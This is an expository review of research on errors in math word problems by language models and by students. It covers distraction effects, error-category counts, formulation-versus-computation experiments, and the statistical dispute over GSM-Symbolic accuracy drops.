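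The evidence for adults is mixed. In 2010 Mattarella-Micke and Beilock reported that adults solved multiplication problems less accurately when the text tied an irrelevant number to the main character. In *When Does the Story Matter*, Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in two studies and found no evidence for the proposed explanation, that a number linked to the main character stays more active in the reader's mind. These experiments compare two ways of presenting an irrelevant number, so they don't measure how much better people would do without it.

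### How far would people have to fall?

Studies of language models often cite this research. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on GSM8K problems with irrelevant sentences added, mentions that irrelevant information can significantly lower the accuracy of some children and even adults. It cites Marzocchi's and Passolunghi's teams, though only Marzocchi's compared problems with and without the extra information.

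The inattentive children in Marzocchi's study solved the plain problems as well as their classmates but did worse when the problems included irrelevant information. If such a drop proved that a language model had never understood the original problems, it would prove the same about these children. A sceptic could accept that and argue that the children had been relying on direct translation, which stopped working when the extra information was added. Equal scores on plain problems can't rule this out. The underlining experiment makes it less plausible as a general account of distraction, because the poor solvers in that experiment could identify the relevant information and still had trouble keeping the rest out of memory.

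Whether a drop in accuracy is evidence of missing understanding depends on how far people who understand the problems would fall on the same test. If a model solves 90 percent of a set of plain problems and 70 percent after someone adds a clause to each, it should be compared with people who also solve about 90 percent of the plain versions and can explain what each problem requires. If they fell to 70 percent too, the model's drop would give no reason to doubt its understanding in particular. If they fell only to 88 percent, ordinary human distraction would account for 2 of the 20 points, and the other 18 would need a different explanation.

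The starting level matters because a solver can only lose correct answers it already had. People who fall from 60 percent to 47 drop 13 points and the model drops 20, but both lose about 22 percent of their correct answers. Some of the loss will also be ordinary inconsistency. Neither people nor models always get the same problem right twice, so both need a second attempt at the unaltered problems as a baseline.

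People and models would also need the same instructions. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* that people write mathematics for other people, so even logically superfluous information can affect how a reader interprets a problem. Telling both beforehand that some information may be unnecessary would remove much of the reason to think that every number must be used.

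Above all, a comparison of people and models would need to use the same problems for both. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, argue that many of the irrelevant clauses in earlier tests of models are too easy to spot. Their version of the Weng problem adds that she earns $5 for every 30 minutes of housecleaning, though yesterday she only babysat. Dutch pupils successfully ignored the number of countries in a cycling race, but we can't infer much from that about how many of them would ignore the housecleaning. None of these researchers gave people and models the same problems. The best available figure for ordinary pupils is Hickendorff's, a drop too small to detect, and we can't assume that people in general are as distractible as the children in the clinical studies.

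## Counting the kinds of error in models' written solutions

To count models' errors, researchers usually give a model a set of problems, keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer, read each chain of thought, and assign the error to a category. Some read the solutions themselves, and others have another language model do it. Newman's interviewers could ask students what they thought they had to do, but someone reading a chain of thought has to infer this from the calculations, because models often just repeat the problem's sentences before calculating.

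### Counts from 2022 to 2024

In 2022, LaMDA solved only about 14 percent of GSM8K problems, even with a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues read 50 of its wrong solutions and sorted them by the correction each needed. A calculator would have fixed 8 percent. Another 16 percent had a wrong number in otherwise sound reasoning. For example, LaMDA calculated a coach's yearly hours by multiplying her 15 hours a week by her hourly pay of $30 instead of by 50 weeks. A further 22 percent lacked one step. The other 54 percent needed substantial rewriting, and almost all of these involved misunderstanding the text.

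LaMDA miscalculated more often than the 8 percent figure suggests. Another 34 percent of the solutions contained a calculation error alongside some other fault, bringing the total to 42 percent. As under Newman's rule of stopping at the first failure, the share attributed to calculation errors depends on how the researchers classify solutions with more than one kind of error.

Wei and colleagues also sorted 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, and found 20 misunderstandings, 18 missing steps and 7 others. In one problem, Tracy cuts 4 feet of wire into 6-inch pieces. The model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 pieces. The 540-billion-parameter version converted the 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8. It corrected many of the errors in all three groups, so scale improved more than reading.

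Misunderstanding accounted for a much smaller share of errors in another count from 2022. The developers of Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text, examined 201 problems that their 62-billion-parameter model solved and their 8-billion-parameter model didn't. They attributed 82 of the smaller model's errors to incorrect reasoning, 70 to incorrect calculation, 22 to misunderstanding the question and 16 to incorrect facts. The count leaves out problems that neither model solved.

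Ding, Ma and Yan (2024), in *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems*, sorted errors by small models with about 7 billion parameters. Of 42 errors on GSM8K, they attributed 14 to comprehension, 17 to logic, 8 to calculation and 3 to equations. The 28 errors on SVAMP, a collection of simpler word problems, split 10, 8, 6 and 4 in the same order. Comprehension accounted for about a third of the errors on each set, and comprehension and logic together for 74 percent on GSM8K and 64 percent on SVAMP. The samples are so small that the SVAMP errors are compatible with a true comprehension share of about 20 to 55 percent.

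Ding and colleagues don't say who assigned the categories, and their examples show how hard it is to assign them. They define a comprehension error as misunderstanding what the problem asks for, such as working out Zachary's push-ups when the question is about David's. Their example of a logic error is a question about how many more books than action figures are on a shelf. The model subtracts the 5 action figures from the 12 items and answers 7. If the other items are all books, 7 is the number of books, so the model has answered the wrong question, which fits their definition of a comprehension error.

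### The September 2026 count

The most detailed recent count is by Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the 2024 model whose internals Qu and Gomes examined, on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a set of competition problems ranging from secondary school to early university level. They read 583 wrong solutions themselves and sorted the errors into 21 classes within five broad categories.

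| Category | Labels | Most common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 | Applying a theorem where it doesn't hold (77), drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow (57), choosing wrongly among candidate answers (38) |
| Understanding the problem | 185 | Misreading a figure, table or graph (69), ignoring a condition (53), adding a condition (31), misinterpreting a condition (27) |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | Wrong numerical calculation (61), wrong algebraic step (39), miscounting (31) |
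| Mathematical concepts | 32 | Misremembering a theorem or formula (19), confusing two concepts (13) |
| Other | 52 | Reaching the right conclusion but giving a different final answer (37), no real error (15) |

A solution can fall into several classes, but this was fairly rare. The 583 solutions have 634 labels, so at most 51 solutions have more than one.

MATH supplies its diagrams as drawing code, so Llama has to work out from the code what the drawing would look like, which is a different task from understanding a story. Without the 69 labels for misread figures and tables, 116 understanding errors remain, fewer than the 135 in arithmetic and algebra.

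Many of the problems aren't word problems. One asks for the radius of a circle given its equation, though another is a word problem about a car that drives 120 miles at 60 miles an hour and returns at an unknown speed. Nearly half of the 583 come from the hardest of the five levels, and the most common error, misapplying a theorem, could hardly occur in Weng's babysitting problem. The count is therefore better evidence about competition mathematics than about grade-school word problems. Yoshida and colleagues don't report how well independent coders would agree on the error classes.

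### One wrong solution, several labels

In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver, and the task is to find how many are gold. The answer is 70, but LaMDA calculated 110 − 30 = 80 silver coins and then 110 − 80 = 30 gold coins. Wei and colleagues call this a misunderstanding because the model didn't recognize 110 as the total, but the second subtraction makes sense only if 110 is the total.

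Other labels fit the same two lines of working at least as well. The model may have misread a condition, taking "30 more gold coins" to mean 30 gold coins. It may have used the wrong equation, since the number of silver coins is (110 − 30)/2. Or it may have made a logical error, because 30 gold and 80 silver coins contradict the sentence about gold that it had just copied out.

The problem has the same structure as the boys-and-girls question, where Ellerton and Clements classified most of the students' errors as formulation errors. The mistake classified as misunderstanding in LaMDA would therefore probably be classified as a formulation error in a student.

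The categories for ignored conditions differ just as much. In one MATH problem, a friend has at least 200 eggs, with one left over whether the friend packs them in twelves or in thirteens. Llama answered 157, which gives the right remainders but is less than 200; the correct answer is 313. Yoshida and colleagues class this as a failure to understand the problem. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) lists ignoring a core condition as a reasoning error. If we counted all 53 ignored conditions as reasoning errors, the September count would have 63 understanding errors from text and 283 logical errors.

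Some schemes have no category for misreading the question. *DeCoVec* (2026) has the coder choose among calculation, misuse of concepts, flawed logic and endless repetition. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) has eleven categories, none for misreading. *MathDebugger* (2025) divides 610 wrong answers into logic, computing and expression errors. By contrast, *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) separates misreading the question from setting up the wrong equations, violating a constraint and reasoning badly. The coin error could fit at least three of these categories.

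Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Implicit to Explicit*, attribute over 90 percent of small models' errors on word problems to misunderstood "logical relationships". They had GPT-4o classify errors as logical relationships, computation or misreading. But their definition of logical relationships includes telling relevant from irrelevant information and choosing operations by meaning instead of keywords, which leaves little for the misreading category. In one of their examples, with 2 percent interest on each of five phones, a model charged the interest once for each month of payment instead of for each phone. Wang and Zhang say that it misinterpreted the phrase "for each unit", but they present this as a failure of logic.

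The table compares the main counts. The middle column combines logic errors, setup errors and missing steps. Some rows don't add up to 100 percent because the studies also had other categories.

| Count | Understanding | Logic or setup | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, LaMDA on GSM8K | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Minerva with 8 billion parameters | 11% | 41% | 35% |
| Ding and colleagues, GSM8K | 33% | 48% | 19% |
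| Yoshida and colleagues, share of labels | 29% | 36% | 21% |
| *MathDebugger* | no category | 52% | 38% |

The models and problems also differ, so definitions can't explain all of the variation. But they explain enough that we can't use the figures in the "Understanding" column to judge whether one model reads better than another.

### How far coders agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa tends to be high when the choice is simple. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), coders only had to decide whether a model mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable, and kappa was 0.94 to 0.96. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which isn't about mathematics, kappa was 0.80 when people judged whether an answer was right but at most 0.41 when they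 assigned it to one of 13 types.

Raw agreement can overstate how consistently labellers identify errors. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a language model labelled errors in the reasoning of AI agents. The model agreed with the people on 88 percent of decisions, but kappa was only 0.54 because the labellers mostly marked errors as absent. When one person marked an error, the other marked the same one only a little more than half the time.

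Coders can agree well on mathematical errors when the categories are few and broad. *MathDebugger* reports agreement of 0.70 to 0.91 for its answer types, measured with a version of kappa for more than two coders. Wang and Zhang's results also barely changed when they replaced GPT-4o with two other models, and a manual check of 100 cases agreed with the labels over 95 percent of the time. These results suggest that the coders applied the definitions consistently, but they don't show whether the definitions are good.

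Language models are much less reliable with longer lists of error types. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o nine error types and solutions that each contained a single error. It chose the correct type 36 percent of the time and often changed its choice when asked again. They then had GPT-4o describe errors in its own words and grouped similar descriptions, which raised its accuracy to 83 percent.

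Sun and colleagues applied this method to 304,865 wrong solutions by 15 models. The share of errors labelled "misunderstanding of problem requirements" fell from 11.9 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo to 4.8 percent for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. The number of these misunderstandings fell by 84 percent and the number of all other errors by about 58 percent, so misunderstandings seem to have declined faster as models improved. But this is only one of 39 labels, and others, such as overlooking a constraint, may also involve comprehension. OpenAI also hides o1-mini's full chain of thought, so GPT-4o could judge only the solution displayed afterwards.

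Some of the errors may come from the problem rather than the model. Sun and colleagues trace many of GPT-4o's errors on SVAMP to ambiguous wording. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) also reports answers that were counted as errors but were consistent readings of an ambiguous text.

### Whether the chain shows what produced the answer

Even if coders agreed perfectly, the written steps might not show how the model reached its answer. There is good evidence, though, that the steps affect the answer. When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write its reasoning after the answer, it solved about 6 percent of GSM8K, no better than with no reasoning and less than half its score when it reasoned first. Writing a row of dots before the answer didn't help either, so the content of the steps makes a difference.

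A model's final answer doesn't always follow from its steps. In 37 of the 583 solutions that Yoshida and colleagues read, Llama reached the right conclusion and then gave a different final answer. The explanation can also be wrong when the calculation is right. One problem asks how many pieces of pie the guests took if 14 of 40 are left over. LaMDA wrote that they ate 14 and left 26, reversing the two amounts, but correctly answered 26. Error counts miss right answers with faulty explanations because they cover only wrong answers. On MATH, about 8 percent of the larger Minerva model's right answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to about 30 percent at the hardest level.

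A chain of thought that ignores a condition also doesn't show that the model couldn't understand it. When Yoshida and colleagues added reminders to the instructions, such as one to check that all conditions had been extracted, Llama identified 157 eggs as too few and found the right answer. Across 4,300 problems, however, the reminders only reduced its wrong answers from about 1,111 to 1,079. Worked examples can help much more. In Wang and Zhang's tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 73 percent of GSM8K without examples and 90 percent with a few before the question. This eliminated nearly two-thirds of its errors without further training, although misunderstood relationships had supposedly caused over 90 percent of the original errors. The examples may have helped it reason, or just shown it how to present an answer. Either way, most of the errors didn't reflect a fixed limit on what the model could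 understand.

The counts do support the more modest claim that when models from 2022 to 2024 write out their steps and get a multi-step word problem wrong, the arithmetic is usually not the only mistake. Wei and colleagues tested this without relying on error categories, by having a program redo the arithmetic in the written solutions of five large models. On GSM8K, this eliminated only about 3 to 6 percent of each model's wrong answers. On MAWPS, which has simpler problems, it eliminated 27 percent of LaMDA's, so arithmetic errors account for a larger share of wrong answers when a problem is easy to set up.

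## Experiments that separate setting up a calculation from carrying it out

The results of an error count depend on how the coders label wrong solutions. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing formulation and computation separately, much as Cummins and colleagues did when they gave first-graders both the marble story and the bare calculation 6 − 2. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues did this with language models, using four versions of each problem.

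| Version | Question | Correct answer | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 | Formulation and computation |
| Bare arithmetic | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | Computation |
| Expression with numbers | Same as the original | 12 × (50/60) | Formulation |
| Expression with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) | Formulation |

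The researchers tested versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 to 32 billion. The problems came from GSM8K and SVAMP, a collection of simpler word problems. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the GSM8K problems with letters in place of numbers. The researchers then put the original numbers back into each expression, checked that it gave the right answer, and corrected the faulty ones by hand.

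A program graded the expressions that used numbers by checking whether they had the same value as the correct expression, so 60 − 50 would apparently pass as an expression for Weng's pay. Using letters rules out most such coincidences, because 60 − y isn't generally equal to x × y/60. GPT-4o-mini graded the expressions that used letters, and agreed with the researchers on 94 percent of 120 samples.

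### With and without written steps

When the models had to answer GSM8K problems without a chain of thought, they made fewer errors setting up the calculation than carrying it out. Llama-3 8B gave a correct expression with letters in place of numbers for 45.7 percent of the problems, and Qwen2.5-32B did so for 76.8 percent. Both did much worse on the bare arithmetic. Studies of students usually find the reverse, with more failures before the calculation begins.

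Cheng and colleagues then let the four largest models write out their steps. The table shows how many percentage points this added to their GSM8K scores.

| Version | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Bare arithmetic | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
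| Expression with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

These gains also show how badly the models computed without written steps. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, a gain of 58.2 points means Qwen2.5-32B solved at most 41.8 percent of the bare expressions when it had to answer immediately. Llama-3 8B solved at most 35.2 percent.

The arithmetic test was demanding, though. A GSM8K problem takes between two and eight operations, and without a chain of thought the model had to give the final value immediately. Most people would also do badly at this without writing anything down. Newman's students could write down their working, so their results are more comparable to the models' results with a chain of thought. In that condition the computation problem mostly goes away, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that redoing the arithmetic in written solutions corrected few of the wrong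 answers on GSM8K.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought mainly helps with computation and does little for formulation. The first claim is well supported, but Llama-3 8B's scores make the second less certain. With a chain of thought, the model solved at least 64.8 percent of the original problems but gave the right expression with letters for only 56.7 percent. If solving a problem requires formulating it, the model must have formulated more of the originals than the test with letters suggests.

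One possible explanation is that the model had seen some GSM8K problems in training and remembered the answers. Cheng and colleagues mention this kind of leakage as a possible contributor to the gains on the originals. Another possible explanation is that setting up a problem one step at a time, with actual numbers, is easier than writing a single expression in letters for the whole story. In that case, a chain of thought may help formulation by more than the 6.7 points in the table.

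Replacing x, y and z with randomly chosen letters also lowered scores slightly. Without a chain of thought, Llama-3 8B's score fell from 45.7 to 41.0 percent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 61.5 to 58.0. The letters don't change the problem, so some of the errors on this version come from unfamiliar notation rather than from misunderstanding the story.

### One-step problems and distractors

The result changes when the arithmetic is easy. SVAMP problems need only one operation, and even the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did the bare arithmetic well, often better than either formulation task. Whether formulation or computation is the bottleneck therefore depends on the problems as well as the model, as it did for the Malaysian and Australian students.

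Some SVAMP problems contain numbers that the solver doesn't need. In one, Paco has 26 salty cookies and 17 sweet ones, eats 14 sweet and 9 salty, and the question is how many salty cookies are left. The answer is 26 − 9 = 17, and the numbers of sweet cookies are irrelevant. Cheng and colleagues don't report separate scores for these problems, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra numbers affected formulation, computation or both.

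They suggest that arithmetic errors may be the main reason models score lower on altered problems, including those with irrelevant context. This is plausible for problems with larger numbers or more steps, but these results give little reason to extend it to irrelevant clauses. The evidence for an arithmetic bottleneck comes from GSM8K, which has no distractors. On SVAMP, which does have them, the small models often did worse at setting up the calculation than at carrying it out.

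### Finding the operation inside the network

Separate scores show that a model can set up a calculation and carry it out, but not that it does one and then the other when it answers a problem. Qu and Gomes describe Llama-3.3-70B as working in this order. Cheng and colleagues looked for the same sequence in smaller models using activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another.

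Llama-3 8B processes text in 32 successive layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and the last token's final hidden state determines what the model writes next. In one problem, someone has 5 apples and buys 3, so the answer is 5 + 3 = 8. In a second, the person eats 3 instead, so the answer is 5 − 3 = 2. The experimenter runs the model on the "buys" problem and saves the hidden states. Then, while the model works on the "eats" problem, the experimenter replaces the last token's hidden state at one layer with the saved state from the "buys" problem and lets the model finish.

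The patch scores 0 if it makes no difference and the model still favours 2, and 1 if it completely restores the model's preference for 8. Repeating this for each layer shows where the information that distinguishes buying from eating starts to affect the answer. In Llama-3 8B, this happened around layers 13 and 14.

The researchers located the numbers by patching between pairs of problems with the same operation but different numbers. These patches began to have an effect around layers 15 and 16, and the result appeared around layer 18. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B went through the same stages in the same order, but in later layers.

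The researchers also tested whether they could transfer the operation without the numbers. They took a state from a problem whose solution was 5 + 3 and patched it into one whose solution was 11 − 7. If the patch carried over only the addition, the model should add 11 and 7 and move towards 18. It did so when the patch was at layer 13 or 14. Patches at later layers also carried over the 5 and the 3, and by layer 18 the model answered 8.

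The operation could even come from a problem that used letters instead of numbers. Putting a state from a problem with the answer x − y into one with the answer 5 + 3 made the model prefer 2 to 8. This worked about equally well when the two stories were worded differently. So the model seems to represent subtraction in a form that doesn't depend on specific numbers or a particular story.

However, this doesn't show that the model represented the situation. A solver who uses direct translation also chooses an operation before calculating, and "buys" and "eats" are good keywords for addition and subtraction. A better test of comprehension would patch between problems in which the keyword suggests the wrong operation, like the one where Suniti has 3 fewer shells than Aarthi.

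The problems were also very simple, with one or two steps and numbers up to 50, and the models answered without writing any steps. Llama-3 8B got only 16.5 percent of the two-step problems right, so the researchers analysed those only in the Qwen models. The experiment therefore suggests that, for very short problems, models set up the calculation before they carry it out. It can't show whether a model keeps to that order when it writes out a solution with many steps, where it may set up and compute one step before setting up the next.

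### The same story with bigger numbers

Researchers can also separate the two skills by keeping the story and changing only the size of the numbers. This makes the arithmetic harder, but the correct expression has the same form. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a tool named GSM-Ranges. They chose 100 GSM8K problems with one- or two-digit numbers and no division in the solution, then replaced the numbers at six levels. At level 1, each new number has as many digits as the old one. At level 6, the new numbers are between 1 million and 10 million, except that the researchers enlarged only one side of each multiplication. For example, the number of classes a dance teacher gives each weekday changes from 5 to 3,124,213.

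Each problem had 50 versions at each level, and the models wrote out their steps. To classify the wrong answers, the researchers had GPT-4o translate each written solution into a short computer program that redid the arithmetic. They called an error non-logical, meaning a mistake in arithmetic or in copying a number, if the program gave the right answer, and logical if it didn't. They gave GPT-4o the numbers in the problem but not the full text, because with the full text it tended to correct faulty reasoning. The researchers checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

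The table shows the percentage of answers with each type of error for six of the models. The figures for o3-mini, a reasoning model, are based on only 100 problems per level.

| Model | Logical, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Non-logical, level 1 | Non-logical, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
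| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At level 1, logical errors are much more common than non-logical ones for every model, which agrees with the error counts from models' written solutions. At level 6, most of the small models make more non-logical errors than logical ones. So the same stories can make either formulation or computation look like the main weakness, depending on the numbers in them.

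The rise in logical errors is more surprising, because the required reasoning hasn't changed. The adults in Thevenot and Oakhill's marble experiment also changed their approach when the numbers got bigger, but they switched to a different correct method, whereas the small models more often chose a wrong one. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that large numbers are unfamiliar to the models, since about 95 percent of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000. In most models, logical errors rose more between levels 1 and 3 than between levels 3 and 6, as one might expect if all numbers above a certain size are about equally unfamiliar.

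Larger numbers seem to make Gemma 2 2B less reliable at setting up a problem rather than unable to do it. When the model answered 100 problems once each, with some randomness in its choice of words, its logic was correct on 74 at level 1 and 59 at level 6. When it had 48 attempts at each problem, its logic was correct at least once on 92 at level 1 and 94 at level 6. More attempts also give the model more chances to hit on the right method by luck, so this doesn't show that it understood 94 problems.

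### Arithmetic inside and outside a story

Shrestha and colleagues also took the calculations that models had got wrong in their written solutions at levels 1 and 2, and gave them to the same models without the story. The models got most of them right. Llama 3.2 3B had got 1,480 calculations wrong at level 2, but apparently got only 127 of them wrong when given the calculations alone. For GPT-4o, the figures were 40 and 20. The researchers conclude that models calculate less accurately inside a story, perhaps because they learned arithmetic mostly from bare calculations.

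The experiment exaggerates the difference because it repeats only the calculations that went wrong. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its sums wrong in either setting, but not always the same ones. On a second try, it would get right many of the sums it had got wrong in the story, even though the story had made no difference. To measure the effect of the story, the researchers would also have to repeat the sums the model got right, some of which would now go wrong.

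The drop from 1,480 errors to 127 is so large that I doubt it is all due to chance. If it isn't, these models differ from the high school students in Koedinger and Nathan's study, who made fewer arithmetic errors with decimals when the numbers were part of a story. A small model may get less help from the story and more distraction from the surrounding text.

GPT-4o and o3-mini solved nearly all of these problems at level 1, and o3-mini did about as well at level 6. Researchers need harder mathematics to find weaknesses in stronger models. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems as realistic scenarios, some without making the reasoning more complex, and tested 61 models. They conclude that near-expert scores on benchmarks haven't fully carried over to problems where the solver must find the mathematics in a description.

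### New names and numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind makes much smaller changes. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In one of the original problems, a boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings his total to 62 toys. The solver has to find how many balls were in the tube. One of the new versions uses the numbers 71, 47, 30 and 238 instead.

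The researchers gave 25 models eight worked examples and had them write out their steps. Most did worse on the new versions than on the 100 originals. Accuracy fell from 53.0 to 41.4 percent for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and from 88.0 to 82.1 percent for Phi-3.5-mini. GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95.0 to 94.9 percent.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. With only new names, scores varied between sets of 100 problems, but the original score was near the middle of the range. With new numbers, scores were lower and varied more. The researchers took the drops and the variation as signs that models match problems to similar ones in their training data instead of reasoning formally. They also suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into that data.

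The results with new names don't fit well with the idea that the models remembered the exact text of the original problems, because new names should then have lowered their average scores too. A model that had learned a solution pattern without the names could still do well on problems with new names, but difficulty with arithmetic could also explain why new numbers had a larger effect.

### How much variation to expect

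Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, dispute both the evidence and its interpretation. They first point out that scores on sets of 100 problems will vary even if the model's reasoning doesn't change. If a model has a 79 percent chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on different sets will have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1 percent on the new versions, with a standard deviation of 3 points and a gap of just over 12 between its best and worst sets. Its scores varied less than this calculation predicts, probably because some templates are consistently easy for it and others consistently hard.

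The same uncertainty affects the score on the originals. There are only 100 of them, and Gemma2-9B solved 87, so on the same assumptions its true success rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. Its average on the new versions is just inside that range.

Ivanova and colleagues tested whether each model's drop was statistically significant, which conventionally means that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5 percent of the time. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. When they compared groups of seven less closely related models, they found weak evidence of a general drop.

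Even these four significant results are doubtful. In the *GSM-Symbolic* table of scores, several base models have the same average and standard deviation on the new versions as their counterparts trained further to follow instructions. Such pairs rarely get exactly the same score, so one result may have been copied into both rows by mistake. Two of the four significant differences, the large drop for Gemma-7b and the improvement for Llama3-8b, involve these base models, and a later repeat of the experiment found neither.

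### When small errors add up

Ivanova and colleagues also offer a different explanation for a drop, which is that larger numbers cause a few more errors at each step, and these errors accumulate. In the toy template, the number of bouncy balls ranges from 85 to 200, although the original answer was 14. The researchers measured how often Phi-3.5-mini got additions of different sizes right, and used this to estimate its accuracy on the template's three operations. With the template's numbers, the chance of getting all three right was

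0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 0.82

With numbers closer to the original, it was

0.955 × 0.954 × 0.950 ≈ 0.87

The difference is 4.5 percentage points, though no step's accuracy fell by more than 3 points. Phi-3.5-mini's actual drop on the whole test was 5.9 points. A model could therefore set up every new problem as well as the old ones and still lose several points.

But this estimate is for one template, and the same calculation for Llama3-8b-instruct gives a difference of only 0.8 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions, and found that the two sides were equal in 98.9 percent of equations for GSM8K and 98.3 percent for the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 96 to 93 percent, which accounts for 2 or 3 points of the model's 8-point drop.

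Arithmetic mistakes explain an even smaller share of the wrong answers when the problems get longer. In one of the templates, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute at first and $0.50 a minute after 10 minutes. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on bills above $10, which raises the number of calculations from roughly four to eight. On the templates with two extra clauses like these, 97.1 percent of Gemma2-9b-it's equations were correct. At that accuracy, eight calculations would all be correct about 79 percent of the time, but the model solved only 41.8 percent of the problems. Most of its wrong answers must therefore have had another cause, such as applying the wrong rate to some of the minutes.

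Errors in formulation can accumulate too, so a steep decline on longer problems doesn't by itself show that the model isn't reasoning. If Gemma2-9b-it had been as accurate on the extra steps as on the original ones, doubling the number of steps would have lowered its score from 79 to about 63 percent. Its actual score is well below that, which suggests the added clauses also made individual steps harder. This estimate is rough because the phone problem may not be typical.

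### The reply from the GSM-Symbolic researchers

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in a 2025 revision of their paper. They had treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as a fixed value and tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it. Most of the drops they checked were significant by this test. They accept that the drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but deny that those assumptions describe reasoning.

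They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, and someone who doesn't should fail every time. In their example, a pupil who can do all the grade-school questions on a test but none of the high school ones scores 50 percent, but it would be misleading to say that each answer had a 50 percent chance of being right. The important question is whether a model that solves a problem still solves it when only the names change and the arithmetic stays the same. Gemma2-9b often did, but not always.

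This is a better argument than the one based on average scores, because arithmetic with larger numbers can't explain the failures. But it needs a human comparison, which the researchers don't provide. They admit that people are not perfectly consistent either, but believe that the variation is extremely small on simple problems. Newman's interviews suggest otherwise, at least for children. Ellerton and Clements classed about a fifth of the errors as careless, usually because the student got the same question right on a second attempt. If understanding required perfect consistency, these students wouldn't have understood the questions either.

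### Repeating the experiment

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models, all openly available. This gave them the result for each question, which Ivanova and colleagues didn't have. The table compares some of the new scores with those from 2024.

| Model | 2024, originals | 2024, new versions | 2026, originals | 2026, new versions |
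|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 39.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-7b | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 33.0 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama3-8b | 61.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 69.9 |

The 50 versions of a template resemble one another, so they don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence. Długosz and colleagues allowed for this with a mixed model, a statistical method that separates the effect of interest from differences between the templates. In words, the formula is:

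log-odds of a right answer = average level + adjustment for the template + effect of being a new version

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4. The adjustment accounts for some templates being harder than others. The last term, which applies only to the new versions, shows whether a model does worse on them than on originals from the same templates.

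This effect was significantly negative for 8 of the 20 models. With 20 tests, about one would be significant by chance even if there were no real effects, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. Some of the other drops may still be real. In the repeat experiment, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. With only 100 originals, the test can easily miss a real drop of that size in a single model.

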